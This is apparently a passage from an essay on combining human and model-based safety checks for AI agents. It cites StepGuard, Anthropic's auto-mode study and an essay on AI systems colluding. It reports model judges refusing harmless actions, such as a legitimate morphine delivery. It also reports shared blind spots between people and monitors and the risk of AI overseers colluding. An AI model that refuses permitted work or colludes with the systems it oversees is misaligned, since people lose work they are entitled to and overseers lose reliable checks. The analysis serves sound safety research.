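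A language model can judge the remaining requirements, but less consistently than a fixed rule, which always gives the same answer for the same input. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a model's judgment can vary from run to run. Models can also be biased towards refusing. *StepGuard* (2026) analyses 307 harmless cases that its model-based check wrongly classed as unsafe. In 43.6% of them, the agent was using a sensitive tool for a legitimate purpose. A model with this bias might reject the hospital robot's plan to deliver morphine to patients who need it.

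Combining checks helps only to the extent that they miss different things. Anthropic's study with paid testers allows a rough test of this for a person and a model. The person and auto mode missed the same 110 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If their errors had been independent, they would both have missed about 100, so the overlap was only slightly larger than chance. But adding the person to auto mode would have caught only six more commands, because the testers approved nearly everything.

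For language models, the essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* recommends that different systems propose, execute and oversee plans, and that people choose the plan with advice from other AI systems. It argues that systems with different histories and aims, and few ways to communicate, would find it harder to collude. The essay offers no measurements and discusses deliberate cooperation, not shared mistakes, but similar training could plausibly cause both. In auto mode, one Claude model judges another. Wu and colleagues used models from two different developers, but this did not make up for missing information, and their judge still refused 61.8% of the harmless twins when it had no report of the effects.
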